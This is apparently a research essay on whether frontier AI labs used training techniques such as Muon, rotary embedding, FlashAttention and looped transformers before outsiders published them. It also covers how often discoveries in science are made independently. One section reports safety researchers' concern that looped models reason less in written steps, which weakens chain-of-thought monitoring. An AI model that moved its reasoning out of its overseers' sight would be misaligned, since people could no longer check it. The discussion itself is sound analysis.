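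If a lab had something like Muon earlier, it was most likely Google. Its researchers published an optimiser called Shampoo in 2018, and with its running averages turned off, Shampoo changes the parameters by exactly UVᵀ. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) credits Shampoo with hinting at the idea, and mentions a 2022 paper by Tuddenham and colleagues that equalised the strengths before averaging over recent steps. Muon averages first, which works better in practice. Google engineers needed only a few changes to get from Shampoo to Muon. The settings file from an old training run would show whether they made them, but nothing public shows that they did.

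### How soon the labs followed

The table gives the earliest good evidence of each technique at a leading lab. It omits Meta and Moonshot because they were arguably followers.

| Technique | First public | Evidence at a leading lab | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | July 2020 | OpenAI tests it in 2021 | 6 to 17 months |
| Rotary embedding | March 2021 | Google publishes PaLM in April 2022 | 13 months |
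| FlashAttention | May 2022 | An OpenAI engineer has written a version by the end of 2022 | At most 7 months |
| DPO | May 2023 | OpenAI offers it to customers in December 2024 | 19 months |
| Muon | October 2024 | OpenAI hires Jordan around the end of 2024 | About 2 months, but no confirmed use |

The labs may have adopted the first four techniques much faster than the table suggests, because they had usually been using a technique for some time before outsiders could see it. The degree of use also differs between rows. Google had validated rotary embedding at scale, whereas Tillet's code shows only that someone at OpenAI was testing FlashAttention.

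### Why outsiders got there first

All five techniques were cheap to try. A 25-minute run on eight GPUs cost around $10 at 2024 prices, so Jordan could test dozens of changes for less than the price of a laptop. Dao could measure the speed of attention on a single GPU. AI Dungeon players needed only a subscription, and thousands of them were trying strange prompts at once. OpenAI had far more computers than any of these people, but it didn't have thousands of employees experimenting with GPT-3 in their free time.

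Outsiders would have had trouble testing more expensive techniques. DeepMind trained more than 400 models to correct OpenAI's scaling law, and reinforcement learning on chains of thought gave large gains only with a strong base model. We should therefore expect outsiders to find better software, simpler formulas and useful prompts more often than techniques whose benefits appear only in very large runs. Chain-of-thought prompting is an exception, which outsiders could find because OpenAI let a game company use its largest model.

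The people who found these techniques also had good reasons to publish. Academics need papers, and Jordan's blog post apparently led to a job. The gamers presumably enjoyed showing off what they had got GPT-3 to do. Zhuiyi wasn't training models that competed with Google's, so it had little to gain from hiding a better way to encode position. Leading labs usually do train competing models, so they have more to gain from secrecy.

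These five cases are also famous successes. For each one, many published optimisers and attention methods never worked outside the paper, and in 2021 RoFormer's 0.2-point gain in translation didn't look very different from their results. To benefit from outside research, a lab has to work out which ideas are worth testing on a large model. EleutherAI did some of this work for rotary embedding and Moonshot did it for Muon, and both published their findings.

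## Did OpenAI's Astra use an idea that was already public?

On 1 September 2026, a few days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model used recurrent depth, a design also called a looped transformer. The idea wasn't new, as the title of flyingpenguin's *OpenAI Astra “Secret Technique” Actually a Decade Old* suggests, although the report presented it as a secret technique. If the report is right, OpenAI's real secret was probably that looping is worthwhile in a frontier model.

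### Running the same layers twice

An ordinary transformer passes each token through its stack of layers once and then predicts the next token. A looped transformer feeds the output of all or part of the stack back through the same layers before it predicts the next token.

Nanbeige4.2-3B is a small open-weight example that the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin released in July 2026. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, explains that it runs its 22 blocks twice, making 44 block applications. Application 23 reuses the parameters of block 1, application 24 reuses those of block 2, and so on. The table compares this with two ordinary designs, leaving out the embeddings and counting 2 FLOP for each use of a parameter.

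| | 22 blocks, run once | 22 blocks, run twice | 44 different blocks, run once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the blocks | 3 billion | 3 billion | 6 billion |
| Block applications per token | 22 | 44 | 44 |
| Computation per token | 6 billion FLOP | 12 billion FLOP | 12 billion FLOP |
| Sets of keys and values to store per token | 22 | 44 | 44 |

Compared with 44 different blocks, looping saves the memory for 3 billion parameters, or 6 gigabytes at two bytes each. It doesn't save computation or reduce the store of keys and values that the attention step keeps for earlier tokens, because a block produces different keys and values on its second pass. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) reports that sharing one set between the two passes halved this store but made the model consistently worse. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, found that the second pass effectively doubled the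 peak memory for attention, which made the model hard to use on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. Each extra loop also adds to the wait for every token (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026).

Looping is therefore most obviously useful on a phone or laptop, where memory for parameters is scarce, and it is less clear why a company with OpenAI's data centres would want it.

### Looped transformers from 2018 to 2026

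Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues published the idea in *Universal Transformers* (2018), a year after the transformer itself was published. Most of them had worked on it at Google Brain or DeepMind. Their model applied a single block repeatedly, and one version could stop earlier for some tokens than for others, using a method Alex Graves had published in 2016. On questions about short stories, this version averaged 2.3 steps per token when the answer depended on one fact and 3.8 when it depended on three. Łukasz Kaiser, a co-author, later joined OpenAI, so OpenAI had known of the idea for years.

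Interest in reusing parameters faded as models grew larger, but it came back in 2025. That February, Google researchers described in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) how they had looped a four-layer model up to 12 times. They fitted its accuracy with this formula:

accuracy = α log D + β

Here D is the effective depth, which is four times the number of loops, and α and β are fitted constants. Each doubling of the depth therefore adds about the same amount of accuracy. On a group of simple reasoning tasks, α was 1.19 times as large for looping as for adding new layers, so looping helped slightly more than adding parameters did.

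In the same month, *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) described a much larger model, with 3.5 billion parameters, trained on 800 billion tokens of text. It has two blocks at the start, four in the middle that loop, and two at the end, so with r loops its depth is 2 + 4r + 2. During training, r varied around an average of 32, which gives a depth of 132. The Information reportedly likened OpenAI's design to this one.

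The looped blocks contain about 1.5 billion parameters, and the rest of the model about 2 billion. Running the looped blocks 32 times and the rest once takes about as much computation as a 50-billion-parameter model. 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026) reported that the model had scored as well as one with 50 billion parameters, but Geiping and colleagues claimed only that it used as much computation. They could do only one large run, so they couldn't compare it with an ordinary model that used the same amount of computation.

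ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, took part in the next big attempt. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained two models called Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens. They started with eight loops, but the training became unstable, so they went down to four. On most benchmarks, the Ouro models matched ordinary models with two to three times as many parameters. Looping made the models better at combining facts but didn't help them store more. Looped and ordinary models both held about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter.

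Zhu and colleagues wrote that it was still "unproven" whether looping would bring frontier-level gains at a practical scale. They thought their results were a good sign, but their larger model had only 2.6 billion parameters.

| Model | Published | Parameters | Block applications per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Transformer | July 2018 | Not comparable | 1 block, about 6 to 9 times in one language test |
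| Geiping and colleagues' model | February 2025 | 3.5 billion | 4 blocks × 32, plus 4 run once = 132 |
| Ouro, smaller | October 2025 | 1.4 billion | 24 blocks × 4 = 96 |
| Ouro, larger | October 2025 | 2.6 billion | 48 blocks × 4 = 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | July 2026 | 3 billion, without embeddings | 22 blocks × 2 = 44 |
| Loopie, larger | July 2026 | 20 billion, 2 billion active | 27 blocks × 2 = 54 |

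### Is looping worth the computation?

A lab could have read all the 2025 papers and still reasonably ignored them. Looping a model four times roughly quadruples the cost of training it, and the lab could spend that money on a bigger ordinary model instead. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the larger Ouro model, with 2.6 billion parameters and four loops, should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion. They write that the bigger ordinary model usually performs better, and that looping had so far offered no clear path to flagship models with a trillion parameters.

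Their own model, Loopie, was meant to change this. It is a mixture-of-experts model that runs each block twice before moving on to the next. They compared the 20-billion-parameter version with an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model that took equally long to train on the same hardware. Loopie was behind at first, overtook the ordinary model after about 600 billion tokens, and was still ahead at 800 billion, when the comparison ended. The ordinary model uses 3 billion parameters per token, so by the crossover it had trained on about 200 tokens per active parameter, ten times Chinchilla's ratio. A lab that stopped its test before the crossover would have concluded that looping wasn't worthwhile.

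Gao and colleagues estimate that Loopie's blocks do about 1.4 times as much arithmetic per token as the other model's. The two models still took the same time because Loopie stores fewer layers, which left room in memory for larger batches and let the chips work more efficiently. Another company's chips and software might not give the same benefit.

Raschka describes a stricter comparison from September 2026, called SMELT, in which researchers matched looped and non-looped models on computation per token, total number of parameters and the size of the store of keys and values. They trained models with up to 54 billion parameters and estimated that the looped ones needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation to reach the same loss. This is a compute-equivalent gain of 1.07 to 1.22 (1/0.932 and 1/0.82), at best about the size of the small multipliers that Amodei says frontier companies regularly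 find.

More loops don't seem to help much. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* reports that more than two passes brought only marginal gains and made training slower and less stable. Gao and colleagues also settled on two. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) tested up to 32 loops on small models and found that the gains shrank with each increase, and eventually the models got worse.

### What has OpenAI confirmed?

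OpenAI doesn't appear to have confirmed that Astra loops. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the report in a post on X that Raschka reproduces. He wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

This neither proves nor rules out looping. OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's depth, but suppose it had 100 layers. Astra could then run up to 200 blocks per token, counting repeats. Those could be 200 different blocks run once each, 100 run twice, or 50 run four times. Even Geiping and colleagues' model, with its 32 loops, would be within the limit.

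In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, Kahn (2026) writes that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited how far it used the looped design, which would confirm that Astra uses it. However, Pachocki's statement doesn't mention loops. He didn't deny them either, although a denial would have been the simplest way to calm people if Astra had none. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping, but notes that nobody official has confirmed it.

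In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) reported that some architectural changes improve how well a model reasons without written steps. Its summary doesn't connect this with Astra. The articles that followed The Information's report mostly repeat that report, so they add little independent evidence. The claim that Astra loops is plausible but undocumented.

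OpenAI also may not have been the first leading lab to use looping. In April 2026 an outside programmer released code based on a guess, openly presented as speculation, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos used it. This shows that people were already thinking of looping as something a leading lab might do.

### What OpenAI may have kept private

If Astra does loop, OpenAI probably decided on this before Loopie and Nanbeige came out in July. The Nanbeige team found that training a looped model from scratch worked much better than converting an ordinary one, and two months would have been very little time to train and test a frontier model that way. OpenAI could have learned the mechanism from Google's 2018 paper, but the largest public examples at the time had only a few billion parameters, so it would have had to find out for itself whether looping was worthwhile in a model of Astra's size.

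OpenAI would also have had to solve some engineering problems. Zhu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on Ouro and got no significant improvement. One problem was that the usual software for generating answers quickly is designed for models in which every token takes the same path, whereas Ouro could stop looping early. They also tried a fixed four loops, which trained normally but didn't raise the scores, perhaps because the models were small and had already been heavily fine-tuned. Astra is a reasoning model, so OpenAI must have got reinforcement learning to work on whatever design it uses. If that design loops, OpenAI could have avoided the software problem by fixing the number of loops.

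### Would the news push rivals to copy it?

Safety researchers worried that a looped model would write down less of its reasoning for people to check. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said this might be the worst development for AI safety so far (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about its imitators. They expected other companies to see OpenAI's use of looping as permission to adopt it and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the same point in a reply to Pachocki, writing that even if OpenAI went no further, "others might". Pachocki had a related fear, and wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". By stating a limit on Astra's depth, he told competitors that OpenAI had not got ahead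 by making its models vastly deeper.

Others thought the alarm was overdone. Raschka called looping "just a tiny architectural tweak". A model that runs 32 layers twice does about as much hidden computation per token as one that runs 64 layers once, and nobody had raised an alarm about ordinary models getting deeper. Raschka credited Astra's performance mainly to better training methods and data.

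This answer works well for Astra but less well for later models. Developers fix an ordinary model's depth when they design it, while a looped model can sometimes run more loops after training. Geiping and colleagues trained theirs with 32 loops on average, and users can set it to 64. The small benefit from extra loops in published tests may be the best protection against a race to add ever more of them.

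Rivals learned almost nothing about the mechanism from the news. Two days after the report, 凤凰网 used public papers to explain looping to Chinese readers. Rivals did learn that a leading lab had probably found looping worth using in its main model, and knowing that a technique works can save time even without the implementation details. They didn't learn how many loops OpenAI used or how much the loops helped.

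Some readers may have overestimated how much computing power looped transformers save. Kahn wrote that studies had shown them matching ordinary transformers with 50% to 90% less. Savings that large are plausible for parameters, but SMELT estimated savings of 6.8% to 18% in training computation. A company that started a looped model because of the September report would probably have to train it from scratch, so by early December it was too soon to tell whether any company had started one.

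## How often was a leading lab first?

Nobody seems to have counted how often leading labs were already using a technique when someone else published it. The closest substitutes are two studies of who published the techniques behind well-documented models. They give very different shares, mostly because they include different things.

### Who published the techniques in open models

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the models they were built on. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, attributes 7 to academia and 29 to industry, though much of that industry is outside today's leading labs. Barnett gives only a sector and a country for each innovation, so the table below sorts the innovations by where each paper's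 authors worked. Some papers had authors from several organisations, so another person's count might differ by one or two.

| Where the authors worked | Innovations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Google, including DeepMind | 7 | The transformer |
| OpenAI | 1 | Training a model to fill in missing text |
| Meta | 5 | Predicting several tokens at once |
| DeepSeek | 5 | Small and shared experts |
| Nvidia | 3 | Splitting each layer's arithmetic across chips |
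| Microsoft | 3 | ZeRO, which saves memory when many chips train one model |
| Other companies | 4 | Rotary position embedding |
| A university and companies together | 1 | A method for 8-bit arithmetic |
| Universities | 7 | FlashAttention |

Google and OpenAI published 8 of the 36 innovations, or 22%. Adding Meta would raise this to 36%. Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work, and 10 of the innovations come from Meta and DeepSeek, which built the two models. Without those 10, the share is 31% for Google and OpenAI and 27% for universities.

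Only five of the innovations are in both models, and each came from a different organisation. The transformer came from Google, rotary embedding from Zhuiyi, ZeRO from Microsoft, a way of splitting text into tokens from a British university, and the AdamW optimiser from a German university.

Universities write most of the papers on large general-purpose models, but a much smaller share of the papers whose techniques end up in those models. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counts 4,851 academic papers, 1,425 from industry and 239 from elsewhere. About three quarters are therefore academic, compared with a fifth of Barnett's list.

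Barnett also estimated the hardware behind each innovation. About half needed no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which fit in one server. The true share may be lower, because 13 of the 36 innovations have no hardware figure, including Chinchilla scaling and all five of DeepSeek's own contributions. Eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed could repeat the experiments in the original transformer paper in about three and a half hours, but would need more than a year to repeat DeepMind's experiments for Chinchilla. These estimates cover only published experiments, so they leave out failed attempts and, often, later tests showing that a technique holds up in a large model.

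The computation needed for an innovation has also been growing by about 2.5 times a year, not counting innovations that needed almost none. If the hardware trend continues, the median innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. A count based on recent models may therefore overstate what universities and small companies will contribute next.

Google has a much larger share in an older count. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, looked at the ten largest publicly documented language models of mid-2023. They identified 26 innovations used in at least one of these models, including some for post-training and prompting. Google, not counting DeepMind, originated 14, OpenAI 5 and Meta 3. Across the ten models, Google's innovations accounted for 55 adoptions, OpenAI's for 19 and Meta's for 13.

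This count can't show how labs compare with universities. It was meant to compare companies, so it left out innovations with only academic authors, such as Adam, the optimiser that AdamW modifies.

The two lists also divide up the field differently. Cottier and colleagues count the 2017 transformer paper three times, for the general design, the version with an encoder and a decoder, and its way of marking position, while Barnett counts it once. Nine of Barnett's entries are ways of spreading a training run over many chips, a subject missing from the older list. Nvidia and Microsoft published four of the nine. Cottier and colleagues call their choices somewhat arbitrary and note that dropping a single entry would put Meta ahead of OpenAI.

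Neither count shows who *used* a technique first. Nvidia published its method for splitting layers across chips in September 2019, and the method would be in Nvidia's row even if Google had already been doing something similar for a year.

### Two techniques with most of the gain

A count gives the transformer the same weight as a slightly better way of removing duplicate web pages. Gundlach and colleagues tried to estimate what each change was worth. They put the total gain in training efficiency at about 3,360-fold, comparing an LSTM with the methods of 2023 at the training budgets of 2023. Their total breaks down like this:

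| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold |
| From OpenAI's scaling advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they included, such as mixture-of-experts | 2.6-fold |

Because these gains multiply, their shares must be calculated from their logarithms. By that measure, the first two changes account for 88% of the total. Google published one and DeepMind the other. A lab that had kept only these two secret would have hidden most of the efficiency gain but only 2 of Barnett's 36 innovations.

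I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the experiments behind these estimates used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and under 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, while the conclusions extend to compute several orders of magnitude larger. Epoch AI, discussing what appears to be an earlier version of the estimates, gave a total of over 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP. The estimate for Chinchilla is better supported, because *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) had separately put it at two- to fourfold.

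The breakdown also leaves out better training data, which may matter more than anything in its last row. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). They took a public model recipe and a public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models using the combinations. With 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. The 2019 recipe already used the transformer, so the recipe gain excludes the transformer's contribution.

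Only four of Barnett's 36 innovations concern data or tokens. Yet a closed lab could most easily have a large private advantage in data, because it can describe a model's design in full without disclosing how it filtered the text. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) credits data with most of the gains, though he saw Muon and DeepSeek's changes to attention as signs that other techniques were starting to contribute more.

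Weighting by efficiency also undervalues some changes. Patel and Han stress that many changes to models were valuable because they made very large training runs possible, which tests on small models hardly measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards among the changes that can't really be measured as efficiency. They would get a weight of about zero, although ChatGPT and o1 depended on them.

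One could instead try to measure the labs' private advantage directly, without knowing what it consists of. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, allowing for training computation, release date and developer. For the best models, computation explained 80% to 90% of performance. This suggests that secret techniques were not the main reason the top models led, at least up to March 2025.

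But the "secret sauce" in this study is whatever makes one developer's models better than expected from their computation, including good data and careful engineering. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used its computation about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times. Other companies have studied many of DeepSeek's techniques, so these estimates are probably a poor measure of who had the best techniques.

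### Fourteen well-known cases

The next table asks about use as well as publication. It treats Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot as followers, and "first known use" includes experiments.

| Technique | First publication | First known use in a leading lab | Evidence for that use | Who was first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern mixture-of-experts layer | January 2017, Google | Google, by then | Documented | A leading lab, which published it |
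| Transformer | June 2017, Google | Google, by then | Documented | A leading lab, which published it |
| Preference training with deep networks | June 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind | Both, by then | Documented | Leading labs, which published it |
| Looped transformer | July 2018, Google | Google, by then | Documented | A leading lab, which published it |
| Chinchilla scaling | March 2022, DeepMind | DeepMind, by then | Documented | A leading lab, which published it |
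| Scaling law for size and data together | September 2019, Rosenfeld and colleagues | OpenAI, by then | Asserted by OpenAI | Close to a tie |
| Recipe for a strong reasoning model | January 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot | OpenAI, by September 2024 | Documented | A leading lab, in secret |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | July 2020, game players | OpenAI, 2021 | Asserted by an OpenAI researcher | Outsiders |
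| Rotary embedding | March 2021, Jianlin Su | Google, by April 2022 | Documented | An outsider |
| FlashAttention | May 2022, mostly Stanford | OpenAI, by the end of 2022 | Documented | Outsiders, as far as anyone knows |
| Direct preference optimisation | May 2023, Stanford | OpenAI, by December 2024 | Documented | Outsiders, as far as anyone knows |
| Small and shared experts | January 2024, DeepSeek | OpenAI, by August 2025 (small experts only) | Documented | A follower, as far as anyone knows |
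| GRPO | February 2024, DeepSeek | None known | None | A follower, as far as anyone knows |
| Muon | October 2024, Keller Jordan | None confirmed | None | An outsider, as far as anyone knows |

Leading labs published five of the fourteen techniques themselves. Outsiders or followers published the other nine. Of those, OpenAI already had the reasoning method and says it already had the scaling law, which makes two of nine, or 22%.

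For chain-of-thought prompting and rotary embedding, there is fairly good evidence that at least one leading lab did not have the technique. The last five are unknown. If a leading lab was secretly using all five, the rate would be seven out of nine, or 78%.

The true figure for these nine is probably in the lower half of that range, because leading labs had little need for direct preference optimisation or GRPO. But this is a guess about the labs' motives, and a single old settings file could disprove it.

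The rate also depends on how we describe each technique. The reasoning row covers a recipe for a strong model. If it instead covered rewarding chains of thought that reach the right answer, the first publication would be Stanford's in March 2022, and there is no sign that a leading lab had the method before then. The rate would then start at one in nine.

The Chinchilla row may also omit some prior use. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew about Chinchilla scaling before DeepMind published it. If so, DeepMind's closest rivals learned much less from the paper than its fame suggests. Shlegeris regularly talks to researchers at these companies, but he gives no date or source for this claim, so it is weaker evidence than anything marked "documented"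 in the table.

Shlegeris has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about reinforcement learning on chains of thought. If OpenAI could misjudge its rivals that badly, an outsider's guess that the labs already have a technique is weak evidence that they do.

### Why these cases are not a sample

All fourteen techniques are famous, most of them because they worked, but most published techniques never become famous. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Narang and colleagues that tested many proposed changes to the transformer in the same software and found that most didn't help. A later study found the same for models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. A typical published technique, then, may well not have been in use at any leading lab, because it wasn't worth using.

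Fame could also push the rate up. A technique gets more attention when a leading lab turns out to have built a product on it, as OpenAI did with o1. Journalists then look into its history, whereas nobody investigates whether Google had privately tried an obscure optimiser.

The two published counts have a different gap, because they omit the models most likely to contain private techniques. Barnett used only open models, and Cottier and colleagues left out GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 because too little was known about them. None of these lists can include a technique that a lab still keeps secret and nobody else has found.

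### A study that would give a real rate

A proper study would start from a random sample of papers. Türkoğlu's study shows how this might work. It took a random sample of 40 from 64 eligible reports on open-weight models and examined which of their novelty claims came with a proper test. Two language models from different companies read each report and had to support every answer with a quotation, which a script checked against the text. A third model settled disagreements. Of 73 claims that a design or training method was new, 19 came with a controlled comparison.

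Both readers listed the same 51 claims, but another 53 appeared on only one reader's list. If it is this hard to agree on what a report presents as new, a study of prior use should settle its list of techniques before anyone checks whether labs were already using them. It should also describe each technique both broadly and narrowly, and report the results for each description.

Suppose researchers draw 200 papers from 2020 to 2023, half on techniques that later appeared in open-weight models and half on techniques that didn't. Someone with access to a lab's old code, experiment logs and settings files then looks for the earliest trace of each technique, recording separately when the lab knew of it, tested it, validated it at scale and deployed it. If the true rate at which the lab was first were 40% in one group, chance alone would usually shift the estimate from its 100 papers by no more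 than 10 percentage points.

The search would also need to be tested. Labs lose logs and rename things, so searchers may find no trace of a technique that was in use. The researchers could include some techniques that the lab is known to have used by a certain date, and count how many the searchers miss. They could also include a few made-up techniques that no one has used. If the searchers report finding those, they are accepting matches too easily.

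The same people could also draw a random sample of changes from the lab's training code and check how many had been published by then. This would show how much of a lab's work is still private, which a study of published papers can't show.

A lab would have to agree to the study, and would risk exposing methods it still uses. Limiting the study to techniques at least three years old and publishing only totals would reduce that risk. Data from even one lab would greatly improve on the current evidence, although a lab that volunteers may not be typical.

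Without any lab's help, researchers could give former employees a random list of techniques and ask for dates and details. Their memories would be less reliable than logs, and confidentiality agreements would prevent some of them from answering. But the employees wouldn't choose the techniques, so the list could include ones their lab had overlooked.

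## How common is independent discovery in deep learning?

Even if no leading lab has a technique when a paper describes it, another group may be about to publish the same thing. The sociologist Robert Merton thought this was normal in science. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post about his work, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", meaning discoveries that two or more people make independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. He thought the discoveries made only once were the ones that needed a special explanation.

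If Merton was right, most papers speed up progress very little. When a second group is four weeks behind the first, losing the first paper would delay everyone else by about four weeks.

Merton (1963) qualified his thesis in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointing out that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others were working on the same problem. If funders cut that number, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable" for some time. In deep learning, far more people can afford to test a new optimiser than a scaling law, so we should expect more independent discoveries of techniques that are cheap to test.

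### How often do scientists duplicate each other?

We can't calculate the rate of independent discovery from famous examples alone. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries that more than one person had made independently, but they had no matching list of discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several studies that came closer to a full count.

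| What the researchers counted | Share with independent duplicates |
|---|---|
| Academics' current projects, in a 1966 survey | About 2.5% |
| Proteins studied by structural biologists, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | At most 5.6% |
| US patent applications, from disputes decided in 1998–2014 | About 0.02% |

The protein figure is the most useful of these. Structural biologists usually submit their results to a shared database, which keeps them confidential until publication. Researchers could therefore use the database, which has no equivalent in deep learning, to see when two teams had been working on closely related proteins at the same time.

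Clancy uses these rates to estimate what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If the chance that someone else publishes it stays at 2% to 3% a year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years, which is nearly the opposite of Merton's thesis. But the estimate applies to average ideas, and Clancy thinks independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. By 2022, every company with a chatbot or a translation service knew that faster text generation would be valuable, but few people in 2021 could have known that rotary embedding would be.

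### Do breakthroughs come in multiples?

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked only at breakthroughs and sided with Merton. They started with more than 40 million journal articles and used the disruption index, which measures how far a paper replaces the work it builds on:

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

A paper's D is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, minus the number that cite both, divided by the total number that cite the paper, its references or both. If 100 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 80 cite only the references, D is 0.4. The researchers selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2, and counted papers as multiples if they had displaced the same most-cited reference. The number of papers per reference had a long tail, with more large groups than Merton's statistical model predicts.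 The researchers concluded that breakthroughs come in multiples.

However, two papers can displace the same older paper without making the same discovery, and Li and colleagues set no limit on how many years apart they can be. They even state in the title of their main figure that multiple discoveries "are not independent". Their examples include the 1953 papers on the structure of DNA by Watson and Crick and by Franklin and Gosling, a poor example of independence because Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's unpublished data.

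The study also covers little deep-learning research because it leaves out conference papers, where most of that research appears. Li and colleagues calculated D for the transformer paper separately and got 0.03, far below their cut-off for a breakthrough.

If two teams make the same discovery simultaneously and one cites the other, the disruption index can rank one paper at the top and the other at the bottom, according to the University of Virginia's *A New Measure of Scientific Disruption*. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) developed an alternative that uses the citation network to calculate two lists of numbers for each paper, one for the research it draws on and one for the research that draws on it. Two papers with nearly the same second list play a similar role in later work, so they may contain the same discovery.

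This method found 18,417 candidate pairs in physics. Kim and colleagues checked 80 highly cited candidates and judged 64 to be simultaneous, but in 30 of those the same authors had split one finding between papers. That left 34 independent discoveries among the 80, so a raw count of candidates would overstate how often physicists duplicate each other's work.

### Are twins rarer in AI?

*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) applied the same method to 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2025. The table shows how many pairs remained after each filter.

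| Filter | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Same year, and a similar role in later research | 483,809 |
| No author in common | 482,850 |
| At least three citations each from other ICLR papers | 334 |
| Both papers belong to an identified topic | 162 |
| Both belong to the same topic | 4 |

Huang concludes that simultaneous discoveries are "an order of magnitude rarer" in AI than in physics, but doesn't show a calculation for this figure. The citation filter reduces the number of candidate pairs most sharply. Huang counted only citations between ICLR papers, and most of the papers had none, so the filter mainly removes pairs with too little data to judge. The filter is sensible, since one of the most similar pairs before this step matched a paper on networks with an unrelated one on regression. But the number of pairs left depends heavily on how much citation data there was.

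Even the best remaining example of independent discovery is doubtful. Huang describes two robotics papers from 2023 as the first confirmed simultaneous discovery at ICLR. One is about learning which lengths matter when a robot fits objects together, and the other is a benchmark for safe robot hands. Judging by their titles, the papers cover related subjects but don't make the same discovery.

Huang's confirmation test also requires that neither paper cites the other, which would exclude some of the clearest twins in deep learning. In autumn 2022 three groups published versions of flow matching, a way to generate images, and ICLR accepted all three papers. The last cites the other two as concurrent work, so it would fail the test as a twin of either. AI researchers may duplicate each other less often than physicists do, but this study can't establish that.

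### What happens to a forestalled twin?

Huang suggests that preprints, which researchers post online months before a conference, turn would-be twins into citing papers. (Huang also suggests that AI topics change quickly, and that some papers look alike only because they aim at the same benchmark.)

A lack of twins in data like Huang's is very weak evidence about how replaceable the first paper was. Suppose team B is three weeks from finishing when team A posts a preprint with the same idea. Team B adds a citation and posts its own paper anyway, or gives up. Without team A's preprint, the world would have had the idea three weeks later, which seems to support Merton. Now suppose team C had never considered the idea, reads team A's preprint, and builds on it over the next five months. Without the preprint, team C might not have had the idea for years. Huang's data would contain a citation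 to team A in both cases.

Merton's thesis is hard to refute for the same reason. According to an article in the London Review of Books, he argued that single discoveries were "merely forestalled multiples". Defenders of the thesis can say this about any single discovery.

A fairer test is what happens when scientists can't read each other's work. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when scientists' citations to papers from the other side fell by 85%. The titles of the two sides' papers became less alike each year. If communication had only been preventing duplication, the two sides should have started making the same discoveries separately. In a similar example from the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years, and learned after the Iron Curtain fell that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

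War also changes what governments want from scientists, which may explain some of the divergence. AI labs are far less isolated than wartime scientists were, since they hire each other's staff, buy similar chips and test their models on the same benchmarks. Two labs that stop publishing are therefore more likely than those scientists were to duplicate each other's work, though outsiders would seldom find out.

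### Five cases in deep learning

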